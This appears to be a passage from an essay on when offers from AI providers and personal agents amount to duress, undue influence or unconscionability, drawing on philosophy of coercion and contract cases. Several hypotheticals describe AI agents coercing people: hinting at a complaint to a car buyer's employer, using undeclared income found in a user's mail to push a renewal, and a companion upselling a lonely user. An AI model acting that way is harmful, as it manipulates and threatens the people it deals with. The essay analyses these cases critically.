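# When an AI System's Offer Becomes Coercion: The Tests of Duress, Undue Influence and Unconscionability

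## Bargains that courts undo, and AI systems that control access

Courts ordinarily enforce a contract even when one side gets much the worse of the deal, but they make exceptions when one side obtained the other's agreement by improper means. In England, the United States and other common-law countries, where judges have built much of the law case by case, the doctrines of economic duress, undue influence and unconscionability cover most of the exceptions for pressure and unfair advantage. Judges developed these doctrines for dealings among people and the firms they run. Since the autumn of 2026, millions of people have had AI systems that can read their mail, keep their calendars and shop for them. The company that offers such a system, its provider, sets the terms on which they can keep using it.

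### Contract and consent

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. One party makes a proposal of the form "if you do X, I will do Y", and the other accepts it. Each normally gives something in return. For example, a subscriber pays $20 a month and a company runs a service. If one side fails to do what it agreed to, the other can sue for the loss.

Consent matters for two reasons. A contract creates duties that nobody else could have imposed on the parties, and the usual justification for enforcing those duties is that the parties chose them. People also tend to know their own interests, so an exchange that both sides agree to probably leaves both better off. Pressure undermines both reasons. A shopkeeper who pays a gang to leave his windows alone has agreed to the deal and understood it. But his agreement shows only that he prefers paying to having his windows broken, and it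 is a poor reason for holding him to the payments.

Courts cannot insist on agreement free from all pressure. A tenant who must leave by Friday takes the first flat she can find, and a factory with a broken machine pays what the only nearby repairer charges. If need alone undid a contract, few people would be willing to deal with those in need. Courts also cannot know what everyone who signs is thinking, so they judge agreement mainly by outward signs, such as a signature or a click. By that standard, someone who complains of pressure has usually agreed, and their complaint is that the other side should not profit from an agreement it got through pressure.

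For this reason most contracts made under pressure are voidable, not void. A void contract never has any legal effect. An example is a contract "signed" by someone whose hand was seized and dragged across the page. A voidable contract binds both sides until the wronged party chooses to set it aside. Only the wronged party has that choice, so the person who applied the pressure cannot escape a deal that later turns out badly for him. If the contract is set aside, each side returns what it received, as far as possible. The wronged party can also lose the choice by waiting too long or by carrying on with the contract after the pressure has ended. A user pressured into a yearly plan who objects in the first week is in a far stronger position than one who uses the service without complaint until the tenth month.

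### From threats of death to economic pressure

Classical Roman law let buyers and sellers outwit each other. According to *Bargaining and Economic Liberty*, part of an online casebook, it offered no remedy for gross unfairness without fraud, and it defined duress narrowly. The common law of duress also began narrowly, with threats to the body. *Barton v Armstrong* (1973) is a modern example. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, let a businessman escape a deal to buy out a colleague who had made death threats against him. By the early twentieth century, American lawyers also recognised duress of goods, in which one person holds another's property until the owner agrees to pay.

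The extension of duress to economic pressure in general came later and met more opposition. In *Duress Through Civil Litigation*, Dawson (1947) began with the use of lawsuits to extract agreement, and observed that the extension of duress had met the most resistance in this area. The resistance is understandable, since people normally have a right to go to court. English courts accepted economic duress only late in the twentieth century.

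American courts may not have broadened the doctrine of duress as much as Dawson predicted. Some eight decades after Dawson wrote, *Economic Duress in United States Employment* by Harris examined whether the law had moved from a narrow psychological standard to a broader economic one. Harris found that in employment cases the standard had changed in name, but most courts had refused to follow the change, and judges only occasionally found for employees who claimed duress. The survey covers only employment, but it suggests that a broad statement of the doctrine does not guarantee relief.

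### What each doctrine concerns

Economic duress is illegitimate economic pressure that causes someone with no reasonable alternative to agree. In *D & C Builders v Rees* (1965), a customer's wife knew that a small building firm might fail without the money the couple owed it, and she offered it part of the debt or nothing. The firm accepted, but the Court of Appeal let it claim the rest. Threatening to break a contract in this way is a plain example of illegitimate pressure. Threatening to do something lawful usually is not, with exceptions that lawyers call lawful act duress. Business people may also press each other hard. In *Pao On v Lau Yiu Long* (1979), one side refused to complete a share deal until the other changed a guarantee. The Privy Council called this "commercial pressure" and held the parties to the new terms.

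In undue influence cases, the court asks whether one party used the other's trust or dependence to obtain a transaction that the other would not freely have chosen. No threat is necessary. An elderly woman may gladly sign her house over to the adviser who runs her affairs, but her willingness may itself be a result of the adviser's influence.

Courts may refuse to enforce a bargain as unconscionable when both its making and its terms exploit the weaker party. Judges consider what the deal contains and how the parties reached it, including whether the weaker party could read and understand the terms or had any say in them. The exact test and the remedy vary by country. In the United States, a court may strike out a single clause. Exploitation here means taking unfair advantage of someone's weakness or need, which can happen even when that person gains from the deal. A provider therefore cannot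 rebut a claim of exploitation merely by showing that the user was better off with the service than without it.

### Where a proposal from an AI system comes from

A proposal that someone receives through an AI system may have come from the company's managers, the system's own sales talk, or a plan the system formed while carrying out a task.

Often the AI system only delivers terms that the provider's managers have set, as a letter could. These terms can change quickly. OpenAI introduced Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, on 29 September 2026. The same day, it announced a cut in what its $200 plan included, which it cancelled a month later. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that use of a dot would not count against eligible subscribers' allowances for the first month, and that the company would share usage terms for each plan afterwards. The free month was not improper, but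 it meant that the first subscribers could build their routines around a dot before they learned what continued use would cost.

An AI system can also sell or persuade in its own conversational voice. The system, rather than its provider, writes the pitch for one user, in the same conversation where it helps and advises them. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026, comes close to this. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "suggests ideas" proactively. A promotional picture reproduced in Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026) shows Muse asking, "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?"

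A user can ignore that question without penalty, and Meta keeps advertising out of the product. But Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported that shopping was the most common use, that the average purchase came to more than $200, and that Meta planned to charge businesses a fee when Muse helped them complete a sale. That fee would give Meta an incentive to prefer an agent that is good at completing sales. Meta may not act on that incentive, but the same kind of incentive makes people wary of advisers who work on commission.

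An agent may also pressure someone without being told to, because a person sets the goal and the agent picks the means. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Meta's announcement, which promises that Muse can "fill out forms, and negotiate on their behalf". The Jerusalem Post's *Zuckerberg launches 'personal superintelligence' plan, Muse agent* includes selling a car among its tasks. Suppose such an agent is told to get a good price for a car. It might tell a hesitant buyer that another buyer is coming at six, which is ordinary haggling if it is true. It might instead find the buyer's employer online and hint at a complaint. The car's owner asked for neither message, no employee of the provider wrote them, and the buyer never signed up for the service. Who is responsible for such pressure is a separate question from whether it was illegitimate.

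### How personal agents come to control access

Any of these proposals carries more weight when it comes from a system the recipient relies on, and the agents of autumn 2026 are designed to encourage reliance. Muse can connect to a person's email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and smart-home apps. It was at first available only in the United States, with a free basic version and plans for heavier use at $20 or $100 a month. According to Osmonbekov, by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent, and a quarter of them used it daily.

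Dots was first available to a smaller and richer group of users. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, each dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and has its own cloud computer, on which it can work around the clock. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December the company opened Dots to subscribers on its $20 plan, lowering the minimum from $100, and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. By late October, ChatGPT users could also connect their iCloud mail and calendars and, in the United States, their financial accounts.

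Both companies have been most careful with money. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system, opened on 13 November to American subscribers on the Pro plans, that hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. The user sees the total and approves it with a fingerprint or a face scan. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, adds that OpenAI's goal is to eventually give agents more control. Muse works behind a separate program that allows low-risk tasks and requires permission for anything consequential.

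These checks protect users against unwanted purchases but do much less about dependence, which builds up through permissions that users give willingly. In *OpenAI’s Dots*, Voorhees (2026) described how a new dot, an AI agent, starts with its own computer and access to nothing else, then asks for each further tool when a task calls for it. Voorhees found the requests natural and grew comfortable with letting the agent do more. No single permission looks like a decision to depend on a company, and most people would probably not recognise when they had made one.

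Muse's users can disconnect an app whenever they like, and if a provider shut an agent down, the user's mail would still be with the mail company and their savings with the bank. The provider controls only the agent's memory of its user, whatever the agent keeps on its cloud computer, and the jobs it has under way. That control can still be substantial. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes "ongoing responsibilities" such as watching for an unexpected rise in the internet bill, claiming a refund when a television drops in price, and searching for an apartment across several websites. A user who loses the agent halfway through has to find out what it had done and do the rest by hand.

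Economists call what a person loses by changing services a switching cost. The loss may be money, time, data or attachment. Competition partly offsets this cost. Dots and Muse are rivals, the startup Instinct sells a similar agent, and someone who has used any of them for a week can leave with little regret. But after two years, the same person would have to teach a new agent everything the old one had learned, and the provider would know this when it next set prices.

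The same demand, "pay more or the service ends", can be trivial to one user and serious to another. A provider might double its price and give a long-time user thirty days to pay before it deletes the agent's memory. A companion (an AI system built for friendship or romance) might tell a lonely man at midnight how much closer the two of them could be on the more expensive plan. The buyer of the car might pay the deposit because of the hint about her employer. All of them say yes, and all of them might later ask a court for release. The court would then have to decide which of these proposals are hard bargains and which should not bind.

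## Telling an offer from a threat

A threat and an offer can use the same words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the example of "your money or your life". A robber might say it to a pedestrian, and a drug company might say it, in effect, to a patient who will die without its medicine. The pedestrian was in no danger until the robber appeared, whereas the patient was already dying. Most philosophers who have written about coercion since 1969 distinguish threats from offers by this kind of comparison, but they disagree about what to compare the proposal with.

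### Nozick's analysis

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, set the terms of the modern debate in a 1969 essay called "Coercion". Earlier writers had mostly linked coercion with force and with the state's power to punish. Nozick looked instead at how one person can change another's choice by announcing a consequence. In slightly simplified form, he held that P coerces Q into not doing A when all of these are true:

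- P wants to stop Q from doing A.
- P tells Q something.
- What P says is that doing A will lead P to bring about a consequence, one that makes A less attractive to Q than not doing it.
- Q finds this credible.
- Q does not do A.
- Q holds back partly to make the consequence less likely.

Suppose an AI agent selling a car hints that it will complain to the buyer's employer if she walks away. If she believes the hint and pays the deposit partly to prevent the complaint, all six conditions hold. If she leaves anyway, the hint was at most attempted coercion. Some philosophers object to making coercion depend on whether the threat works, since the same threat might work on her one day and fail the next, depending on her mood. The dispute matters little in contract law, because people only ask courts to undo deals they have made.

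A more serious difficulty is that the six conditions also fit a travel agent who does not want a customer to keep her money and tells her that she will get no holiday if she does. Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing the announced consequence with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". People who keep their money normally go without the holiday, but they do not normally face a complaint to their employer.

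### The comparison in symbols

Let *b* be the value of the baseline to the recipient, *c* the value of complying and *r* the value of refusing. Each value includes all the recipient's gains and losses.

- **Threat:** *r* < *b*
- **Offer:** *c* > *b* and *r* ≥ *b*

A proposal can combine a promised gain with a threatened loss. A manager might promise a bonus to anyone who works on Saturday and a pay cut to anyone who stays at home. Philosophers call this a "throffer". Under the formula it is a threat, because a worker who refuses ends up below the baseline. If the recipient would be no worse off for refusing and no better off for complying, the proposal is just a poor deal that they can ignore.

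Suppose a freelance translator pays $20 a month for an AI assistant that holds two years of notes on her clients and the terms they prefer. The assistant is worth $80 a month to her, so she is $60 a month better off with it. The provider then writes that the price will rise to $50 next month, and that it will close her account and delete the notes if she does not agree. If she pays, she is $30 better off, so *c* is 30. If she refuses, she can move to a rival that also costs $20 but is worth only $30 to her without the notes, so *r* is 10. With the notes, the rival would be worth $55 to her, and she would be $35 better off.

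| Situation used as the baseline | *b* | Result when *c* = 30 and *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant continues at $20 | 60 | Threat, because 10 is below 60 |
| The provider stops dealing with her today | 10 | Offer, because 30 is above 10 and refusing leaves her at 10 |
| She leaves with a copy of her notes | 35 | Threat, because 10 is below 35 |

The translator will probably pay whichever baseline a philosopher chooses, since 30 is more than 10. The baseline affects only what we call the proposal. The last row also shows that the new price works on her only because the provider will delete the notes. If she could keep them, she would do better to leave than to pay $50.

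The usual $20 bill is not a threat, even though the service would end if she ignored it. People who stop paying normally lose the service, so for that bill *b* is 10, and refusing leaves her at 10. The demand for $50 is different because she expected to keep the assistant by paying $20.

### What the recipient expected and what others owed her

Nozick's terms "normal" and "expected" can describe what usually happens or what ought to happen. He showed the difference with a slave owner who beats a slave regularly, but one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. If the baseline is what usually happens, this is an offer, because a slave who refuses gets only the beating he would have had anyway. But almost anyone would say the slave acts under threat, because they judge by a moral baseline on which nobody may beat him.

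When the two baselines differ, Nozick proposed using the one that the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the owner's proposal is a threat. In Nozick's other well-known case, a drug addict's regular supplier, who has always charged $20, one day refuses the money and will hand over the drugs only if the addict beats up a certain man. Nobody owes the addict drugs, but he expected to be able to buy them and prefers that baseline, so Nozick counted this proposal as a threat too. If the police had arrested the regular supplier and a stranger then made the same proposal, it would be an offer.

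The difference between the supplier and the stranger is a history of dealing, which the translator also has with her provider. She prefers the baseline of 60, so under Nozick's rule the price rise is a threat. But under that rule, almost any steep and unexpected price rise is a threat. I suspect the supplier's proposal seems so plainly threatening mainly because he demands a beating. If he had asked for $30 instead of $20, fewer people would agree with Nozick.

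It is also unclear how far the recipient's preferences should count. Michael Gorr argued that if they matter when the two baselines differ, they should matter equally when the baselines agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a power company would seem to threaten every customer it sends a final demand.

### Subtracting the proposer

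Harry Frankfurt's baseline avoids this result for ordinary trade. It is the position the recipient would be in without the proposer. Suppose a merchant raises the price of flour from $2 a bag to $3. His customers expected to pay $2, but without him they could not buy his flour at any price. A customer who refuses is no worse off than if the merchant had closed his shop, so the merchant has made an offer.

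That seems right for flour, but it is less clear for a service that becomes more valuable the longer someone uses it. If we subtract the provider only from today onward, the translator is left with a rival that knows nothing about her clients and is worth 10 to her. If we also subtract it from the past two years, she would probably have spent them with the rival, which would now hold her notes and be worth about 35 to her. The provider makes an offer on the first version of the test and a threat on the second. Flour does not raise this problem, because buying a bag from one merchant last month does not make another merchant's flour worse today.

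In a 1973 essay, Frankfurt held that a coercive threat arouses a desire to avoid the penalty so strong that the victim will act on it, whether or not that is reasonable. Some offers might arouse an equally irresistible desire, so on this view they too could coerce. Few other philosophers have required an irresistible desire for coercion, since people often give in to threats calmly.

### Zimmerman's wage offers

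David Zimmerman argued in 1981 that some offers are coercive because of what the proposer did earlier. He imagined a destitute person on an island whom an employer offers a job that pays just enough to survive. She is better off taking the job. But if she is destitute only because the employer stops anyone from building a boat, Zimmerman would compare the job with the life she could have had without that interference, perhaps back on the mainland. The job is worse than that life, so the offer is coercive. If the employer had merely found her there, he might be guilty of exploitation, but not of coercion.

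The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this dispute may be mostly verbal. We can say that the wage offer coerces her, or that the employer coerces her by stopping the boats and then exploits the result. For an AI service, the wording could affect the remedy. If the provider has blocked the translator from copying her notes, this is much like stopping the boats, and her baseline is 35. A court might cancel the new contract if it found the coercion in the price, but if it found the coercion in the block, it might order the provider to release the notes and let her decide about the price. The second remedy seems better to me where possible, because it removes the pressure without requiring a judge to set a fair price for the assistant.

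On Zimmerman's account, a provider makes no coercive offer if it has blocked no alternatives and its product is simply better. Joan McGregor disagreed with this emphasis on causes. In her view, a stronger party can coerce by taking advantage of its bargaining power if the weaker party depends on it and it can influence whether that party suffers a serious harm, such as a loss of life, health or security. The translator's loss of $50 a month is probably not serious enough. A disabled man whose agent orders his medicines could have a much stronger claim of coercion, even if the provider had never obstructed a rival.

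### Wertheimer's baseline of rights

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) drew on American law about contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to medical treatment. On his account, a proposal is a threat if, when the recipient refuses, the proposer will make her worse off than she ought to be. He thought this was often best understood as a proposal to violate her rights. To count as coercion, a threat must also leave her no reasonable choice but to give in, a requirement that courts have developed separately.

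This baseline suits judges, who can find rights in contracts and statutes more easily than they can reconstruct what someone expected. Under it, the answer in the translator's case depends on her legal rights, which her feelings about the price would not reveal. If she is three months into a yearly contract at $20, the provider owes her the assistant at that price for the other nine months, so *b* is 60. If she pays by the month and the provider may change the price with notice, she has no right to the old price. She may still have a right to her notes, which would put *b* at 35.

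Rights to data vary from place to place. In the European Union, people can generally demand a usable copy of personal data that they have given to a service, but it is doubtful whether this right covers everything an agent has inferred about them. The same message from the same provider could therefore be a threat to one user and an offer to another, depending on whether the user has a right to the data.

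Deriving the rights only from the contract is a problem because the provider usually writes it. The provider could add a clause that lets it delete everything without supplying a copy. That would lower *b* from 35 to 10 and turn the threat into an offer, although the only change for the translator would be a clause she probably never read. Wertheimer could fairly answer that what the translator *ought* to have is a moral question as well as a legal one, but this gives up some of the certainty that makes the baseline attractive to judges.

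His approach also does not easily account for justified coercion. A police officer who threatens to arrest a burglar seems to coerce him without violating any of his rights.

### Whether markets can coerce at all

Libertarians use a baseline of rights to defend markets in general. If coercion requires a violation of rights, and a seller violates nobody's rights by refusing to sell, then ordinary market exchange cannot be coercive. On this view, a provider that owns its servers and keeps its contracts can charge $50 or $500 without coercing anyone. The conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition assumes that existing rights are justified. It will not persuade someone who thinks users should own the records their agents build up, even though users do not own them now.

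Robert Hale, an American law professor, took the opposite view in a 1923 essay. He argued that property is a right to exclude people, which the state enforces. A factory owner can keep workers out unless they accept his terms, and can call the police if they try to come in anyway. Workers also have some power over the owner, because they can withhold their labour. Hale therefore found coercion throughout the market, though he did not mean the word as a criticism.

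But his argument also covers a woman who refuses to donate a kidney. The law protects her refusal by force, and the refusal narrows the options of a patient who needs a transplant. If she coerces the patient in the same sense that an employer coerces a worker, knowing that an act is coercive does not help us decide whether to object to it.

One can accept Hale's description and still deny that all coercion matters equally. How much it matters would depend on how important the loss is, what alternatives remain, and how far one person is at the mercy of another's decisions. Coercion would then be seriously objectionable when the only employer in a remote town pays barely enough to live on, but hardly objectionable when the employer is one of dozens. Losing access to an AI image generator would usually matter less than losing an agent that is halfway through a benefits claim.

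I find this more convincing than either of the simple answers, but it does not give a judge a test for contracts. A judge can only uphold the translator's new contract or set it aside, even if coercion is a matter of degree. Contract law handles differences of degree mainly through its other requirements, such as the lack of a reasonable alternative.

### Free tiers, higher prices and features behind payment

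Suppose a provider ends its free tier and gives users a month to subscribe or leave. The message is a threat if we compare it with what users expected, which was that the service would stay free. If we compare it with what they had a right to, it is usually an offer, because nobody owes them a free assistant. A promise could make it a threat by that standard too. If the provider had advertised the tier as free for three years and ended it after one, users who had moved their records there would have a claim to the other two years. What users can reasonably expect also depends on what the provider said at the start. The first subscribers to Dots knew that their free month would end, so they could not reasonably have expected free use to continue.

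A price rise after years of reliance is harder to classify, partly because people do expect some price rises. If the translator's provider had raised its price from $20 to $22, she would have grumbled, but she might have expected it. Most subscribers would not expect a rise to $50. But expecting a lower price does not entitle her to it, and a baseline that treated every surprising price as a threat would include florists' price rises in February. She has a stronger complaint about the notes, because she supplied much of their content and would lose them by refusing.

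The same distinction helps when a provider starts charging for a feature. If it moves video generation to a more expensive plan, a monthly subscriber loses something enjoyable that the provider was free to stop supplying. A subscriber who paid for a year because of that feature has a stronger complaint. If the provider puts the export button behind payment, it is charging users for access to their own material, and probably making it harder for them to leave when prices next rise.

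### Whether habit can create an entitlement

All three cases raise the question of whether a favour can become something owed if it goes on for long enough. In English law, someone who openly crosses a neighbour's field for twenty years can acquire a right to go on crossing it, but not if the neighbour gave permission. The exception makes sense because, if permission could become a duty, sensible landowners would refuse it and put up a fence. A provider whose free tier could become permanent by habit would have a similar reason not to offer one.

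Courts give some protection to people who rely on a promise. In the *High Trees* case (1947), a landlord had agreed to halve the rent on a block of flats because the war had left many of them empty. The judge said that the landlord could not later claim the full rent for the years when flats were empty, but could charge it again once they were full. The same approach seems right for AI services. A provider should not charge a user afterwards for months that it described as free, but it can start charging from a later date.

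Long use does seem to justify giving the user time to leave. A provider that has spent two years encouraging someone to hand over her calendar and correspondence has helped create the difficulty she would face if the service stopped tomorrow. But notice alone is not enough. If an announcement could set the baseline by changing what people expect, the slave owner could turn his threat into an offer by announcing the beatings in advance. Notice helps the translator if she can use the time to copy her notes and set up the rival. Refusing would then leave her at 35 instead of 10, so she could turn down the new price without much loss.

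The retirement of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with devoted users, shows how strong such expectations can be. According to TechRadar's *Time to cancel OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again*, OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, restored it after a swift backlash, and then announced that it would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms the date and adds that the model remained available to software developers through the API. The users' anger was evidence of attachment, but it does not show that OpenAI owed them the model. After the first withdrawal, they also had less reason to expect it to stay.

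### A withdrawal with no demand attached

OpenAI told GPT-4o's users that it was going to withdraw the model. It did not ask them for anything in return for keeping it, and nothing they could agree to would have prevented the withdrawal. A withdrawal like this may be unkind, or even a breach of contract, but it is not a threat in the sense used here, because it does not have the form "if you do X, I will do Y".

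A dispute between two companies in 2026 came closer to the line between an offer and a threat. On 14 August, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, an AI coding tool that ran partly on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, announced that the company intended to stop supplying Cursor after working with it for nearly four years, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, given its experience with Elon Musk's other companies. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided.

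The statement contained no demand. OpenAI did not offer to continue if SpaceX paid more or accepted new restrictions. The change was also less abrupt than it sounded for developers who used Cursor. They could have kept using OpenAI's models there by connecting their own accounts at standard prices, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

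Constantin reported that OpenAI extended the November deadline when it arrived, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The models would stay in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, with stronger protections on how SpaceX could use them and their outputs. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), also described the deal as a reversal of the August plan.

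The August statement may not have been a disguised demand, even though OpenAI ended up with the protections it had complained were missing. A company can mean to end a contract and change its mind when the other side proposes something better. OpenAI also said that technical progress by the two companies had made the agreement possible. Showing that OpenAI made a threat in August would require evidence that it had told SpaceX, privately or by clear implication, that accepting certain terms would prevent the cutoff.

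If there were such evidence, the proposal would be a threat on a baseline of expectation, since Cursor had been receiving the models for years. But it would be an offer on a baseline of rights, because OpenAI could cancel under its contract and SpaceX had no right to further supply.

A provider could try to exploit the distinction by separating the withdrawal from the demand. For example, it could tell the translator on Monday that it is closing accounts like hers, then tell her on Tuesday about a $50 plan that would keep her account open. Neither message looks like a threat on its own, but a court should read them together, as she would.

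### Threats against AI agents that bargain

Programmers who build agents that negotiate for people need a definition of a threat, and some use one that does not mention rights. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine a businessman, Bob, whose AI agent bargains for him in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. A rival, Alice, says she will spend $100 on advertisements against Bob if he does not leave the local market. They define a threat as the announcement of an action that would harm Bob and that Alice would otherwise have no interest in taking.

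The baseline is what Alice would do if she could not use the action to influence Bob. It can also classify some proposals by an AI provider. Closing an unpaid account saves the provider the cost of running it, so the provider has its own reason to close it. If deleting the translator's notes saves almost nothing and serves mainly to frighten her, the proposal looks much more like a threat. But motives are hard to prove, and this definition ignores whether the action is lawful. Alice's advertisements might be truthful, but whether she may use them as pressure is a separate legal question.

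The researchers wanted to make such threats less harmful when bargaining fails. Their method gives Bob's agent a *surrogate goal*, an added goal that does not matter to Bob. In their example, the agent cares as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing. In the formula, *r* equals *b* for Bob, but his agent responds as if *r* were below *b*.

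For this to work, the agent must give in to the new threat exactly as often as it would have given in to the old one. If it gave in less often, Alice would go back to threatening advertisements. She must also believe that the agent really has the surrogate goal. Even then, she has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money, since both threats cost her the same and work equally well. To give her one, the researchers suggest making the agent slightly less willing to yield to the original threat.

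Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of producing this behaviour in language models, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate one. The simplest was to explain the idea in the model's instructions. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, which taught the model to answer the surrogate threat as it had answered the ordinary one. The third split the job into separate requests, in which the model first checked whether the message contained a surrogate threat, then translated any such threat into the ordinary kind, and finally responded to the translation. The fourth used the same steps, but with a model specially trained to translate.

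Fine-tuning and the method with separate requests matched the responses about equally well, and both did far better than instructions alone. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which was already several generations old, so the ranking may not hold for current agents.

The researchers also checked that the agents had not become averse to burning money in general. They included pointless threats, which affected neither Bob's interests nor the surrogate goal, and situations where an agent could prevent money from being burned but nobody had made a threat. Using separate requests caused the fewest side effects because messages without a surrogate threat went to the model unchanged. Bob may still lose his market under any of these methods, since his agent gives in as often as before. He avoids the advertisements only when Alice threatens to burn money instead and his agent refuses.

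## When threatening a lawful act is illegitimate pressure

Showing that a proposal is a threat is not enough to release someone from a contract. The pressure must also be illegitimate. Most disputes about access to an AI service are likely to depend on this element of duress, because a provider usually has a legal right to end the service or change its price.

The leading English decision on lawful threats is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation (Respondent) v Times Travel (UK) Ltd (Appellant)* (2021), usually called *Times Travel*. All five judges accepted that threatening a lawful act can be duress, but held that the travel agent in the case had not suffered it. They disagreed about the test, and the difference could matter to someone who gives up a legal claim in order to keep an account.

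### Threats to break a contract

In the easy cases, a party threatens not to do what it has already promised. In *Atlas Express v Kafco* (1989), Kafco, a small importer of basketware, had won an order from Woolworths, and Atlas, a national haulage company, agreed to deliver the goods for £1.10 a carton. Atlas's manager expected at least 400 cartons in each load. The first load had only 200, and he refused to carry any more unless Kafco paid at least £440 a trip. Kafco could not find another carrier in time and could not afford to lose Woolworths' business, so it signed. The judge held that it did not have to pay the extra.

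*Austin Instrument v Loral* (1971) is the best-known American example. Loral was making radar sets for the US Navy and had ordered gear parts from Austin. When Loral won a second Navy contract, Austin demanded all the new work on gear parts and higher prices on the existing order, and stopped deliveries to get them. Loral asked its other approved suppliers, but none could deliver in time, so it gave in. New York's highest court later held, by four votes to three, that Loral had acted under duress. According to PastPaperHero's *Austin Instrument, Inc. v. Loral Corp., 29 N.Y.2d 124 (1971)*, a set of study notes, Loral could recover whatever it had paid above the original prices.

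The haulier's demand was understandable, since its manager had miscalculated and it was probably losing money on each trip. But it had already agreed to charge £1.10 a carton. If courts enforced the second price, customers would lose the protection of an agreed price once they came to depend on it.

An AI provider that demanded a higher price partway through a fixed yearly plan would be in the same position as the haulier. But if its terms let it raise the price with notice, the translator facing a rise from $20 to $50 would have to show that a lawful threat was illegitimate, which is much harder.

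### The example of blackmail

Blackmail shows that it can be wrong to threaten a lawful act. It is usually lawful to tell a man's wife about his affair, and lawful to ask him for £5,000. But someone who threatens to tell her unless he pays is probably committing a crime. Under the English Theft Act 1968, a demand backed by menaces is blackmail unless the person making it believes that there are reasonable grounds for the demand and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it.

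Kiener and Patterson (2026) explain such cases in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* using Alan Wertheimer's distinction between the morality of actions and the morality of proposals. It can be wrong to offer to refrain from an act for money even when the act itself is harmless or admirable. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of Jack, who knows that a car dealer, Olson, has been tampering with the mileage readings on his cars. Jack threatens to have Olson prosecuted unless he buys back a car. Olson can escape the resulting deal even if he is guilty, because Jack has used the power to report crimes for his own ends. If Jack had threatened only to sue for his money, Olson would have no complaint, since lawsuits exist for that purpose.

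In *The Universe Sentinel* (1982), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a boycott by an international federation of transport unions. The boycott had kept a ship in port until its owners met a list of demands, including a payment to the federation's welfare fund. A majority of the judges let the owners recover the payment. The boycott would ordinarily have been a tort, or civil wrong, so the case did not directly concern a lawful threat. But the judges described duress as "illegitimate" rather than unlawful pressure. Lord Scarman, who disagreed with the result, observed that a blackmailer often threatens something lawful and that what he must justify is his demand.

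Judges cannot simply use the crime of blackmail to test whether a threat to do something lawful is illegitimate. If a claimant argues that such a threat was unlawful because it was blackmail, the court must first decide whether the demand was unwarranted, which is close to deciding whether the threat was illegitimate. In *Times Travel*, Lord Burrows avoided this circularity by setting the crime aside when he considered that question.

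English courts set aside agreements obtained by threats of lawful action long before they recognised economic duress. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a bank discovered that a man had forged his father's signature on promissory notes. Its representatives mentioned to the father that a conviction would mean transportation for life. He agreed to pay the debt and mortgaged his property to secure it, but the House of Lords released him from the agreement. The judges called this undue influence because common law duress was then much narrower, but later judges treat it as lawful act duress.

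An AI agent that can read someone's mail might easily find material for such a threat. Suppose it found undeclared income and suggested that the user renew his subscription if he wanted it kept private. Reporting the income might be lawful, but a court would readily call the pressure illegitimate. The hint about the car buyer's employer is objectionable for a similar reason, because her job has nothing to do with the price of the car.

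### Pressure between businesses

A threat to stop dealing with someone is different, because refusing to deal is an ordinary part of bargaining. In *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher* (1994), CTN, a wholesaler, bought cigarettes from Gallaher, the only distributor of several popular brands in England. Gallaher delivered a consignment to the wrong warehouse, where thieves stole it. Gallaher wrongly believed that the loss fell on CTN, so it demanded the £17,000 price and threatened to stop giving CTN credit. CTN paid, then sued to get the money back.

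The Court of Appeal rejected the claim. Lord Justice Steyn relied on three facts: the companies dealt at arm's length, Gallaher could refuse credit for any reason or none, and Gallaher honestly thought that CTN owed the money. He called its honesty "critically important". Another judge, Sir Donald Nicholls, was uneasy because Gallaher kept the £17,000 even after learning that CTN had never owed it.

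Steyn also noted that the dispute was not between a supplier and a consumer, and his warning that lawful act duress would be rare was about commercial dealings. Most people who use AI assistants are consumers, so they have an argument that CTN lacked, although his remarks do not settle how a court should treat it.

### The airline and the travel agent

Times Travel was a small family business in Birmingham that sold almost only flights to Pakistan on Pakistan International Airline, the only airline flying there directly from the United Kingdom. The airline could end the arrangement with a month's notice. By 2012, many travel agents believed that the airline owed them commission, and some had sued, but Times Travel, under pressure from the airline, had not.

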